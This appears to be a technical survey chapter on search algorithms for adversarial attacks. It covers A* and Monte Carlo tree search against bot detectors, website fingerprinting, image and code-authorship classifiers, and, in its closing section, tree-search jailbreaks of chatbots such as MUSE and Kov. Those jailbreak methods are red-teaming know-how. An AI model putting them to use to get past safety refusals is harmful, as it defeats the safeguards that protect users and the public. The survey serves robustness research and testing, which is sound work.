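A* always finds a cheapest plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. To see why, suppose that a successful plan exists, and let $c^*$ be the cost of a cheapest one.

1. Until A* stops, the open list always contains some input $n$ on this plan that A* has reached at the lowest possible cost. At first, $n$ is the starting input. When A* expands $n$, the next input on the plan takes over this role, or a later one does if A* has already expanded the next.
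2. The rest of the plan from $n$ costs $c^* - g(n)$. The heuristic doesn't overestimate this, so the score of $n$ is $g(n) + h(n) \le c^*$.
3. At a successful input the remaining cost is zero, and so is the estimate. The score is just what the attacker paid to get there. If he paid more than $c^*$, then $n$ has a lower score, and A* takes $n$ off the list first.

The first successful input that A* removes from the list therefore has cost exactly $c^*$. The argument depends on A* testing an input for success when it removes that input from the list. A planner that stopped as soon as it added a successful input might miss one with a lower cost.

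The second step is also useful to a tester who runs out of time. Throughout the search, the lowest score on the open list is at most $c^*$, so a tester who stops early still has a lower bound on the cost of an attack.

*Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) points out that a single overestimate can break the guarantee, and heuristics learned by neural networks regularly overestimate.

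Weighted A* deliberately multiplies an admissible estimate by $\varepsilon$, which favours inputs that look close to success and usually shortens the search. The loss has a limit. For the same input $n$,

$$g(n) + \varepsilon h(n) \;\le\; g(n) + \varepsilon\,(c^* - g(n)) \;\le\; \varepsilon c^*,$$

so by the same reasoning the plan costs at most $\varepsilon$ times the minimum. If $\varepsilon = 5$ and the planner returns a plan that costs 100 dollars, no plan in the graph costs less than 20.

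The limit is usually far too pessimistic. In *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the gap to the last inequality, which multiplies the cost of the path so far by $\varepsilon$ only to simplify the formula. They ran weighted A* on 568 problems from planning competitions with six admissible heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. With five of the heuristics, the median plan was optimal at every weight, and three quarters of the plans cost less than 1.15 times the minimum. They included only problems that every combination of weight and heuristic had solved within half an hour, so harder problems might have given worse results.

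A tester can also tighten the limit after the search has finished. The lowest unweighted score, $g + h$, on the open list just before weighted A* stops is a lower bound on $c^*$. Dividing the plan's cost by that score gives a new limit on how far the plan could be from optimal, which is often much smaller than $\varepsilon$.

### The distance to the boundary

A* needs an estimate that is never too high, and Kulynych and colleagues obtain one by imagining an attacker who is free of the graph's restrictions. He can change every feature at once, by any amount, including fractions. The cost of his best attack is the size of the smallest change $\Delta$ that succeeds:

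$$r(x) = \min_{\Delta} \lVert \Delta \rVert \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{goal}(x + \Delta) \text{ is true}.$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features, the $L_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature.

Now suppose that a real attacker moves from $x$ through the inputs $v_1, \dots, v_{k-1}$ to a successful input $x^*$, and that each step costs its length in the chosen norm. With $v_0 = x$ and $v_k = x^*$,

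$$r(x) \;\le\; \lVert x - x^* \rVert \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \lVert v_i - v_{i+1} \rVert .$$

The first inequality holds because the imaginary attacker could also go to $x^*$, though another option may have a lower cost. The second holds because a detour is never shorter than the straight line. The sum on the right is the real attacker's cost, so $r(x)$ is admissible. The straight-line walking time from the station to the woman's front door is admissible for the same reason.

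This estimate is also consistent, meaning that no step lowers it by more than that step's cost. With a consistent heuristic, A* never has to expand the same input twice.

For a linear classifier, whose score is $f(x) = w \cdot x + w_0$, the distance has a simple formula. To bring the score to zero, the change must satisfy $w \cdot \Delta = -f(x)$. Hölder's inequality says that $|w \cdot \Delta|$ is at most $\lVert w \rVert^* \lVert \Delta \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert^*$ is the dual norm of the weights, and the best choice of $\Delta$ reaches this maximum. Hence

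$$r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert^*}.$$

The dual norm is the most that the score can change per unit of cost. If the cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, because the best attack changes only the most influential feature. If the cost is straight-line distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If the cost is the largest change to any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

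In the example, the weights are 2 and 1 and the cost of an attack is the sum of its changes, so the estimate at the start is $7/2 = 3.5$. The true cost is 4 because changes must be in whole steps. If $a$ cannot exceed 2, the lowest-cost attack raises $a$ to 2 and $b$ to 3, and the true cost is 5. The estimate is still 3.5 because the formula doesn't include the limit on $a$. This is a valid but looser lower bound, and A* now needs nine expansions instead of four. Uniform-cost search would need 37.

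An attacker who wants the target to be 75% sure of the wrong answer has to move the input beyond the decision boundary, to the line where the target reaches that confidence. The planner then has to measure the distance to that line, because the distance to the decision boundary could be an overestimate for an input that lies between the two.

### Evading a Twitter-bot detector

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a detector of automated Twitter accounts. Their data described accounts from April 2016 that people had labelled as bots or humans. They used the 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, 1,160 for training and 129 for testing. The target was a logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 65%. The attacks started from the 41 test accounts that it classified as bots.

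The researchers divided each numeric feature, such as the number of tweets or the age of the account, into 20 ranges and gave each range its own bit. An action either moves a feature into a neighbouring range or adds or removes one of six kinds of app used for posting. Each action switches one bit off and another on, so it costs 2 in the $L_1$ norm, and the number of changes in a path is half its cost. The eleven numeric features and the list of apps allow up to 13 quadrillion different accounts, so the whole graph is too large to examine even when duplicates are merged.

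On average, it took 2.2 changes (standard deviation 1.6) for the detector to classify a bot as human, and 3.9 (standard deviation 2.7) for it to be at least 75% confident. For one account, the detector's confidence that it was human rose from 12% to 54% after two changes: the account stopped using one kind of app and moved up one range in the number of tweets it had marked as favourites. Because A* used an admissible heuristic, these numbers of changes are the lowest possible in this graph.

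Researchers often measure robustness by the continuous distance $r(x)$ alone. The true minimal cost was up to 26 times this distance for the basic attack and up to 486 times for the high-confidence attack. The continuous measure can therefore make a detector look much weaker than it is, because it allows attacks that correspond to no account, such as switching a bit one tenth of the way. However, these ratios are maximums rather than typical values, and a ratio can be enormous even for an account that is easy to disguise. An account almost on the boundary has a continuous distance close to zero but still needs one whole change.

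A* expanded up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search in the basic attack, and 2 to 31 times fewer in the high-confidence attack. The time saved was less consistent, and uniform-cost search sometimes finished sooner despite expanding more accounts. Kulynych and colleagues attribute this to their Python code.

A* saves more work when its estimates are closer to the true cost. The researchers repeated the basic attack with the other two norms, which changed both the step cost and the estimate. With $L_1$, the estimate averaged 2.18 and a step cost 2, so the estimate typically amounted to about one step. With $L_2$ it averaged 0.52 against a step cost of 1.41, and with $L_\infty$ only 0.059 against 1. All three heuristics are admissible, but estimates close to zero give A* almost no help in distinguishing one account from another. The $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ searches expanded somewhat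 fewer accounts than uniform-cost search but took as long, because calculating the estimates used up the time saved.

Weighting sped up the search far more, by a factor of about a thousand with $\varepsilon = 5$. The guarantee at that weight allowed plans to cost up to five times the minimum, but all the basic attacks had minimal cost at every weight tested, up to 10. A few high-confidence attacks cost up to a fifth more than the minimum. Hill climbing did about as well as weighted A* with $\varepsilon = 10$, though it gives no guarantee. The researchers could judge its plans only because they had the optimal costs from A* for comparison.

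They also tried the finished attacks on four non-linear classifiers trained on the same data, as an attacker without access to the real target might do.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Basic attacks that worked | High-confidence attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| Smaller neural network | 83% | 38% | 95% |
| Boosted decision trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 73% | 100% |

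Kulynych and colleagues suggest that the cheapest attacks often exploit a quirk of one model, while high-confidence attacks make an account more like a real person's. That would explain the pattern, but they didn't test it, and with only about 41 accounts, a single account changes a percentage by more than two points. The cheapest attack against the logistic regression may also fool a neural network, but be far from the cheapest attack that does.

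In a further test, the researchers priced the attacks in dollars. Online services charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and 2.5 cents for a like or retweet. The attacker could only increase the four features that these services affect. A successful attack existed for 70% of the accounts in the basic setting and 19% in the high-confidence setting. Where one existed, it cost $35.70 on average in the basic setting and $57.60 in the high-confidence setting. The highest cost was lower in the high-confidence setting ($218.20 against $281.60) because that figure covers only the roughly eight accounts for which a high-confidence attack existed. The researchers used uniform-cost search for this test and left deriving a heuristic for dollar costs to future work.

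### Hiding which website someone visits

Kulynych and colleagues also attacked a website-fingerprinting classifier, for which they had no admissible heuristic. This kind of classifier guesses which site a person is visiting from the pattern of encrypted packets, without reading their contents. A censor could use it to block connections. Fooling the classifier is a defence in this case, because it protects the person's privacy.

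The target was a support vector machine that received the total numbers of incoming and outgoing packets and 100 points from their running count. The data covered roughly 18,000 visits made over Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Half were to 90 websites censored in China, the UK or Saudi Arabia, and half were to 5,000 other popular sites. The classifier labeled 97.8% of the visits correctly.

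Each of the planner's actions adds one dummy packet, incoming or outgoing, between any two existing packets, at a cost of 1. The planner doesn't remove packets because that would damage the page. The 100 points are interpolated from the packet counts, so the number of added packets doesn't correspond to a distance between feature vectors, and the proof of admissibility no longer applies. The planner instead uses the classifier's confidence as a heuristic. This only requires querying the classifier, but the confidence doesn't give a lower bound on the cost. For speed, the planner uses hill climbing, with at most 5,000 rounds.

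Hill climbing succeeded on all 577 visits tested, in 0.8 seconds on average. These visits averaged 1,750 packets, and the planner added 12 on average and never more than 52. Choosing actions at random also succeeded nearly every time and took only 0.3 seconds, but it added many more packets. Existing defences added as many as 3,000 packets, and all but those that added the most succeeded in only 70 to 80% of cases.

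The comparison shows that existing defences are wasteful, but it favours the planner. Kulynych and colleagues tailored the planner's packets to one classifier that they could query freely, and they didn't test whether the altered traffic would fool another. The planner also had the complete record of a visit before it decided where to add packets, whereas a browser has no access to traffic that hasn't arrived yet. The average of 12 packets is only an upper bound on the minimum needed, because the planner used neither an admissible heuristic nor an exhaustive search.

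### When the guarantee holds

The proof requires that the planner can calculate the distance to the target's decision boundary, or a lower bound on it. For a linear classifier, this takes one division. Formal verification methods can do this for some neural networks, but they need far more computation and generally handle only standard norms.

One bound comes from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a classifier's confidence can change as its input changes. If the target's confidence in one class exceeds its confidence in another by a margin $m$, and these confidences change by at most $L_A$ and $L_B$ per unit of distance, then the boundary between the classes is at least $m / (L_A + L_B)$ away. As in the linear formula, this divides the margin by the steepest possible slope.

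*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses the Lipschitz assumption to replace the continuous space of images with a grid. It then runs A* on the grid with an admissible heuristic to find lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. If the grid is fine enough, the result differs from the true distance by at most a known amount. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and Wu and colleagues note that a tight Lipschitz constant is difficult to estimate. If the estimate is too large, the heuristic is close to zero and A* does little better than uniform-cost search, as happened with the $L_\infty$ estimates for Twitter accounts.

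Kulynych and colleagues propose a quicker alternative for non-linear targets, which is to treat the target as linear around the current input and use its gradient in place of the weights:

$$r(x) \approx \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^*}.$$

This makes the heuristic inadmissible. If the score changes faster further along the path than it does at $x$, the formula overestimates the distance to the boundary, and A* may miss the minimal-cost plan. In a test on a support vector machine trained to detect Twitter bots, every attack found this way nevertheless had minimal cost. The researchers could confirm this only by also running uniform-cost search, which a tester with a larger graph could not do. The gradients also took so long to compute that the method saved time only with a weight above 2.

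The second premise is that the cost of each step is its length in a norm. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, object that norms compare categories poorly, and conclude that the method is limited to numeric types such as integers and yes/no features. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, make a similar point with a fraud detector that records which device sent a payment. Replacing an Android phone with an iPhone costs the attacker something, but there is no natural distance between the two. We can compute a distance by giving each category its own bit, but then every change of device has the same length, whatever it costs. Linearising the target doesn't help, because the formula still divides by a norm.

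However, the proof only requires each step to cost at least its length. Kireev and colleagues construct a suitable measure for categories by giving every change to a feature the cost of the cheapest change to that feature. If switching to one device costs $2 and switching to another costs $50, both count as $2. They use this measure to train more robust classifiers, but it also meets the requirement for an admissible heuristic, because it never exceeds the true cost. It can be far below the true cost when costs differ widely.

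The third premise is that the set of actions is complete, because A* only rules out cheaper paths within the graph. Rounding can leave attacks out. Kireev and colleagues restrict numeric features to a grid and warn that a coarse grid, though faster to search, may miss cheaper attacks between its points. The Twitter graph can miss attacks in this way, and it may also include accounts that couldn't exist. It treats the list of apps and the number of apps as separate features, so a plan can remove an app without lowering the count. The average of 2.2 changes is therefore exact for the graph but only an estimate for real Twitter accounts.

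Many attackers don't need a guarantee that their plan is the cheapest. A fraudster with a budget, for example, only needs a plan he can afford. For this purpose, Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search that picks the change that most increases the target's confidence per dollar. In the earlier example where raising $a$ costs 3 and raising $b$ costs 1, it would raise $b$ and find the cheapest plan. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates instead of one took longer and didn't raise the success rate.

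They then compared the greedy search with uniform-cost search on three types of classifier. The median greedy attack had minimal cost, and the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum. For a few inputs, though, the greedy search found attacks with more than 100 times the minimum cost. A tester who reported the greedy cost as the minimum needed to fool the detector would have overstated its security on those inputs by the same factor.

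## Monte Carlo tree search against classifiers

A* saves work only if the planner can calculate a useful lower bound on the remaining cost. Without one, the planner can still run the target, so it can use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges an input by trying random continuations from it and averaging the results. The method is best known from AlphaGo, a program that plays Go.

### How the search works

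The search builds a tree with the original input at the root. Each branch is an action, and each node records how many trials have passed through it and their total reward. A trial has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The planner starts at the root and follows branches down the tree until it reaches a node it hasn't explored yet.
2. **Expansion.** It adds one or more of the inputs that are one action away from that node.
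3. **Simulation.** From a new node, it takes random actions until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit, and it calculates a reward for the outcome.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds the reward to the record of every node on the path back to the root. (Neural networks learn by a different procedure of the same name.)

During selection, the planner has to divide its trials between branches that have done well and branches it has hardly tried. The usual rule is to choose the branch $j$ with the highest upper confidence bound,

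$$U_j = \bar r_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the average reward of the trials through that branch, $n_j$ is the number of those trials, and $n$ is the number of trials through the parent node.

Suppose that a node has two branches and has had 20 trials. Branch A has had 15 of them, with an average reward of 0.6, and branch B has had 5, with an average of 0.4. Their bounds are

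$$U_A = 0.6 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 20}{15}} \approx 1.23, \qquad U_B = 0.4 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 20}{5}} \approx 1.49.$$

The planner chooses B, although its average is lower, because five trials give only a rough estimate of its value. If the next four trials of B also average 0.4, its bound falls to 1.24 while A's rises to 1.25, so the planner returns to A. The logarithm keeps growing, so the planner will eventually try B again. It tries a branch with poor results less and less often but never stops entirely.

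The formula works best when rewards are spread between 0 and 1. If the two averages were 0.006 and 0.004, the second term would determine almost every choice, and the planner would divide its trials nearly evenly.

Averaging can also mislead an attacker. Suppose every trial of one branch gives a reward of 0.3, while another branch gives 0.1 nine times and 1.0 once. The second branch averages 0.19, but it contains the better attack. Averages make sense in a game where chance or an opponent affects the outcome, but against an ordinary classifier, the attacker can repeat the best plan found. *Value Probes* notes that a planner can pass the highest reward up the tree instead of the average.

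### Image features as moves in a game

Tree search against image classifiers dates from *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), which describes the attack as a two-player game. The first player chooses a feature of the image, and the second chooses a pixel in that feature and whether to raise or lower its value. They take turns until the network misclassifies the altered image or the altered image is more than a distance $d$ from the original.

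The features come from SIFT, a computer vision algorithm that finds distinctive spots in an image without using a neural network. SIFT gives each spot a position, a size and a strength. During the random simulations, the planner picks stronger spots more often and favours pixels near the centre of the chosen spot. The planner therefore needs only the target's outputs, without gradients or a substitute network.

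When a play ends, its reward is 1 divided by the distance between the original and the altered image, so smaller changes get higher rewards. A play that exceeds the distance limit $d$ without fooling the network still gets a reward slightly below $1/d$.

Wicker and colleagues allow the second player to cooperate with the first, oppose it or choose at random. In their experiments the players cooperated, so the game is a search by a single attacker who makes two choices for each action. Splitting the action helps because an image has far fewer features than pixels. Even so, Wicker and colleagues estimate that the tree has about $1000^{20}$ nodes for small images and $50000^{100}$ for large ones. Many of these nodes are duplicates, because a plain tree creates separate nodes for the same changes made in a different order.

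The researchers gave the search one minute per image and tested it on 1,000 images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On MNIST it changed 14.1 pixels on average. The comparison figures, taken from an earlier paper, were 8.5 for an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner and 17 to 20 for JSMA, a greedy attack that changes the most influential pixels first. Both attacks use the network's internals. On CIFAR-10 the tree search changed 9 values, against 20 to 25 for JSMA. The CIFAR-10 comparison with Carlini and Wagner is unclear because their figure of 5.8 counts pixels, and each colour pixel has three values.

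The search also worked against a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard photographs. It changed the network's classification of 1,000 images by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 values in each, taking about 0.3 seconds per image. In a test of targeted changes, it switched the classification to green for all 500 images that the network had not already classified as green. In one case, changing a single pixel switched the classification from red to green with 95% confidence.

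These results show that the network was fragile, but they don't show how much the tree search contributed. A network that fails after one or two pixel changes may not need a sophisticated attack. To measure the contribution of tree search, the researchers would have had to compare it with random play on the same features.

### What a finite run guarantees

Wicker and colleagues call their search asymptotically optimal. The game is finite, so the search would eventually explore the whole tree and find the nearest adversarial image among those it can reach. But the tree has $1000^{20}$ nodes, so no run will ever explore all of it.

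If a Monte Carlo tree search stops early, its best attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. Unlike an interrupted A* search, the search gives no lower bound, because it may have found nothing only because it tried the wrong branches.

In practice, the researchers stopped when the best attack had not improved for a set number of trials, such as 10 or 20. For two MNIST digits, the search settled on two-pixel attacks within 50 trials, and the researchers confirmed that these were optimal. A one-pixel attack is also certain to be optimal when distance is measured by the number of changed pixels, because no attack can change fewer.

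For larger images, a lack of further improvement is much weaker evidence that the search has found the best attack. On VGG16, a large network for photographs, the researchers report clear convergence after 20 trials, with attacks that changed between 113 and 287 pixels. If the reward is 1 divided by the number of changed pixels, it is below 0.01 for these attacks. After 20 trials, the second term of the confidence formula is at least 0.54 for every branch, so the rewards could hardly have influenced the search. The results may have stopped improving because further trials were unlikely to find anything better by luck.

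Each move in the experiments also set a pixel to its highest or lowest possible value, instead of changing a value by a small fixed amount $\tau$ as in the proof. An exhaustive search over the experiments' moves would have missed any attack that needed a smaller change.

### Bounds from both sides

Wu and colleagues extended the method in 2018 to look for lower bounds as well. They defined two games. In the cooperative game, both players look for the nearest adversarial image, so the value of the game is the distance to it. In the competitive game, the first player chooses features that make the attack as difficult as possible, and the second looks for the smallest successful change to those features.

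They illustrate the difference with a picture of a cat. To fool the network, an attacker needs to change two pixels if he may change any in the image, three if he is limited to the sky or the cat, four if limited to the trees and five if limited to the grass. In a simple version of the competitive game, the first player chooses one feature for the whole attack. That player's best choice is the grass, which gives the game a value of five. An attacker with a budget of four pixels could therefore fool the network, but not if he were limited to the grass.

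The planner searches a grid of images whose values differ from the original by multiples of $\tau$, and relies on the Lipschitz assumption to cover the images in between. For an image with $n$ values and ordinary straight-line distance, the diagonal of one grid cell is $\tau\sqrt{n}$. If the grid is fine enough, the nearest adversarial image on it is at most half a diagonal further away than the nearest one anywhere:

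$$D_{\text{grid}} - \tfrac12 \tau \sqrt{n} \;\le\; D_{\text{true}} \;\le\; D_{\text{grid}}.$$

"Fine enough" means that no correctly classified grid image has an adversarial image within half a grid cell's diagonal of it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so in straight-line distance this is $14\tau$. If the grid contains an adversarial image, we can reach it from the original by changing one pixel by $\tau$ at a time. At some step, a correctly classified image must be followed by an adversarial one only $\tau$ away, so the condition fails. With straight-line distance, the condition can therefore hold only in a region where the grid contains no adversarial images. We can use the guarantee to certify that a region is safe, but not to measure how close a known attack is to the best one.

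Wu and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bounds in both games. In their version, each node also stores the best image found below it, so averaging doesn't obscure a good attack. The planner chooses branches at random, with probabilities proportional to their confidence bounds, instead of always taking the branch with the highest bound.

For the lower bounds, they used A* in the cooperative game and alpha-beta pruning in the competitive one. Alpha-beta pruning is an exhaustive method from chess programs that skips moves which cannot affect the result.

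The upper and lower bounds remained far apart. For one MNIST image of a 4, tree search found an attack at a straight-line distance of 2.84, while A* could only rule out attacks closer than 0.012, the equivalent of changing one pixel by about three of its 256 shades of grey. The upper bound was more than 200 times the lower one, even though some A* steps took hours. In the competitive game, the bounds for a picture of a ship were closer, at 1.75 and roughly 0.5. The gap widened when the researchers let the planner change more of the image without giving it more steps.

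They then compared their program, DeepGame, with five others on the first 1,000 test images from each collection, counting only images that the network had classified correctly. Each program had a ten-minute limit. SafeCV is the tree search by Wicker and colleagues, and CW is the attack by Carlini and Wagner. L0-TRE repeatedly tightens bounds on the number of pixels an attack must change, and DLV searches the network layer by layer.

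| Program | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

The figures are averages. DeepGame, which used a form of weighted A* in this test rather than Monte Carlo tree search, changed the fewest pixels on MNIST and the second fewest on CIFAR-10. SafeCV is the only method in the table that used Monte Carlo tree search. It changed more than four times as many pixels as DeepGame on MNIST and three times as many on CIFAR-10, and took longer on both.

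DeepGame and SafeCV differ in more than their search algorithms. DeepGame grouped pixels by their influence on the network's answer, whereas SafeCV used SIFT features, which don't depend on the network. Some of DeepGame's advantage may come from this extra information. The grid guarantee doesn't cover the number of changed pixels, so none of the figures in the table has been proven close to the minimum.

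### Disguising the author of a program

*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) uses Monte Carlo tree search to attack classifiers that identify programmers by their coding style. A programmer could use such an attack to stay anonymous, or a malware writer could use it to frame someone else.

The planner could make 36 kinds of edit, each meant to rewrite part of a program without changing its behaviour. The attacker could submit programs to the classifier and see its score for every author, but didn't know which features it used. Because edits had side effects on other features, the planner had to run the classifier to measure their effect.

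Their search differs from standard Monte Carlo tree search in several ways. In each simulation, the planner creates a batch of random sequences of up to five actions and submits the resulting programs to the classifier. The scores show how close each program is to success, so the planner doesn't have to continue every sequence until the attack works. To select a branch, it rotates between three rules, which favour the highest average score, the fewest visits or the most variable scores. After a fixed number of trials, it carries out the first action of the branch with the best average and starts again from the new program.

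The data consisted of 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers, who had all solved the same eight problems in a programming competition. The researchers rebuilt two published classifiers. The one based on decision trees identified the right author in 90.4% of cases, and the one based on a neural network did so in 88.4%.

| Attack | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong author | 99.2% | 99.1% |
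| A chosen author, with two samples of that author's code | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| A chosen author, without samples | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The researchers used 20 programmers, which gave 380 pairs, to test the attacks that targeted a chosen author. When the attacker had no access to the real classifier and planned against a substitute, 52% of the attacks on the decision trees succeeded.

Among attacks that only had to hide the author, most successful ones added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Every altered program gave the same output as the original on the competition's test file, though Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that some replaced functions still behave differently in rare cases. They also asked 15 students and professionals to tell original files from altered ones. The participants classified 60% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With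 so few people, it is unclear whether they could detect the changes slightly or not at all.

Quiring and colleagues chose tree search because a single change often leaves the classifier's score the same, which gives hill climbing no basis for choosing the next change. This is a good argument for looking several steps ahead, but beam search also does that, and they tested neither method. Their success rates therefore show that the classifiers are easy to mislead, but not that tree search works better than the alternatives.

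### Does tree search still compete?

The attacks on image networks from 2017 and programming-style classifiers from 2019 are best read as early demonstrations because their targets are now old. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared Monte Carlo tree search with simpler search on the same classifier with the same number of queries. Recent work on classifiers mostly compares simpler methods with each other.

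*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses beam search to reword texts. Against one classifier, a beam of 10 candidates succeeded on 93% of texts with about 530 queries each, and a beam of 20 succeeded on all of them with about 1,330. A beam of 50 needed about 5,300 queries and could not improve the success rate, but a combined score for success and similarity to the original text rose from 0.47 to 0.52. The number of options considered at each step grew with the beam, so the beam wasn't the only cause. A more elaborate search would have little room to improve the success rate against this classifier, but it might save queries or preserve more of the text.

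Attackers can also save queries by choosing more carefully which words to change. The methods in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) used at most a quarter as many queries as two earlier greedy attacks, but changed two to four times as much of the text. For images, *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) compares an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates and varies them, with repeated local search. The evolutionary search did significantly better on some digits and reached success rates of up to 75% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on MNIST.

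There is better evidence that some attacks require looking ahead. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) studies attacks on systems that infer a program from a few examples, where the attacker corrupts those examples. When one edit was not enough, greedy search failed even with two, because the first edit looked useless until the second was in place. Exhaustive search and beam search with 32 candidates both found the attacks. The targets aren't classifiers, but the difficulty is the one Quiring and colleagues described, and a fairly narrow beam overcame it.

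Beam search also has a practical advantage, since the tester can run many of its calls to the target at the same time. A search that keeps $b$ candidates, tries $k$ continuations of each and goes $T$ steps deep makes $bkT$ calls, or 120 with $b = 5$, $k = 4$ and $T = 6$. *Value Probes*, which concerns language models, points out that Monte Carlo methods search promising branches more, but have to work largely in sequence and use calls for simulations. Running simulations in batches, as Quiring and colleagues do, reduces the waiting time but not the number of calls.

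The most direct recent test of Monte Carlo tree search is in neural network verification. A verifier tries to prove that a region contains no adversarial examples, and splits the proof into smaller problems when it can't solve it whole. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a method similar to Monte Carlo tree search to decide which of these problems to examine first, favouring those most likely to contain an adversarial example. The paper reports speedups of up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10.

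Two months later, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) reported speedups of up to 25 and 80 times over existing verifiers in tests on 690 problems, including some on which an earlier Monte Carlo search had worked poorly. The two sets of figures are maximums against different competitors, so they don't show either method's typical advantage. They also measure the speed of verifiers that have access to the network's internals, whereas an attacker who can only query a classifier faces a different search.

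## Searching conversations with language models

Attackers usually choose from a limited list of changes when they target a classifier, but they can send a chatbot any text, and its replies can vary. A chatbot also doesn't output a label for the attacker to change, so someone has to judge whether a reply contains what the attacker wanted.

### The conversation as a state

In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the attack as a dialogue between two language models. The attacker starts with a question $q$ that the target should refuse and an empty conversation $c_0$. At turn $t$, the attacker sends a message $x_t$, the target replies with $y_t$, and both become part of the conversation:

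$$x_t \sim \pi_a(\cdot \mid q, c_{t-1}), \qquad y_t \sim \pi_d(\cdot \mid c_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} \cup \{(x_t, y_t)\}.$$

Here $\pi_a$ and $\pi_d$ are the attacker's and target's policies, which give the probability of each possible text. The state is the whole conversation so far, because the target's reply can depend on all of it. Two conversations almost never contain the same words, so the planner can't save work by merging paths as it can in a transformation graph.

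A plan is harder to evaluate when the target's replies vary randomly. If a conversation succeeds half the time, estimating that rate from ten repetitions gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A tester can remove this randomness by making the target always output its most likely next word, but a plan found that way may fail at the chatbot's usual settings.

The judge is usually another language model, which reads the question and the reply and returns a score. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o, which had an average accuracy of 88.8% in a manual evaluation. A planner that keeps the highest of many scores will tend to select the judge's mistakes along with the real successes.

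Yan and colleagues test for success after every turn by asking the target the original question in the context of the conversation so far. They don't add this test to the conversation, so a refusal doesn't affect later turns. The test doubles the number of calls to the target. It also requires the planner to return to an earlier point in the conversation, which a tester can do by resubmitting a stored conversation but a person in a single live chat can't.

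### From all possible messages to a few

If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{94}$ possible messages of 20 tokens. The confidence formula used in Monte Carlo tree search gives every untried branch an infinite bound, so the planner would spend each trial on a new first message and never reach the second turn.

The planner needs a proposal policy, usually a language model that reads the goal and the conversation and writes a few candidate messages. With four candidates per turn and five turns, there are at most 1,024 sequences of choices. But the planner can only find attacks that the policy generates, so a good result may come more from the model that writes the messages than from the search.

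Progressive widening lets the number of candidates grow as the search continues. In the usual form, the planner keeps the number of candidates at a state close to $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of trials through that state and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = \tfrac12$, a state has about four candidates after 16 trials and ten after 100. Between additions, the planner chooses among the existing candidates. Promising states receive more trials and therefore more candidates.

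*Kov* (Moss, 2024) widens the tree up to a fixed number of actions and then selects among them. It looks for a short string of tokens to append to a single request, not for a series of messages. It runs one tree search inside another. The inner search uses the gradients of Vicuna-7B, an open model, to plan several token replacements ahead. Each complete eight-token suffix it produces counts as one action in the outer search.

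Each node of the outer search holds the request with its suffix and the reply from the target, GPT-3.5. The reward is the average score that OpenAI's moderation filter gives the reply across eleven categories of harm. Moss estimates each new node's future value with Vicuna-7B, because random simulations from the node would require many calls to GPT-3.5. The whole search needs only ten queries to GPT-3.5.

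Moss tested the method on five harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with three of them without any suffix, four with a suffix from the earlier gradient method GCG, and all five with a suffix from Kov. A difference of one request is weak evidence that one method works better than another. None of the methods worked on GPT-4.

The inner search provides better evidence for looking ahead. On Vicuna-7B, it found suffixes with a lower loss than the same gradient method found without a tree in a comparable number of iterations. This improvement is on the imitation, not on the real target. In the outer search, a reply that scores 1 in one category and 0 in the other ten averages only 0.09. With such small rewards and ten queries, that search may have done little more than keep the best of its suffixes.

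### Refining a single prompt

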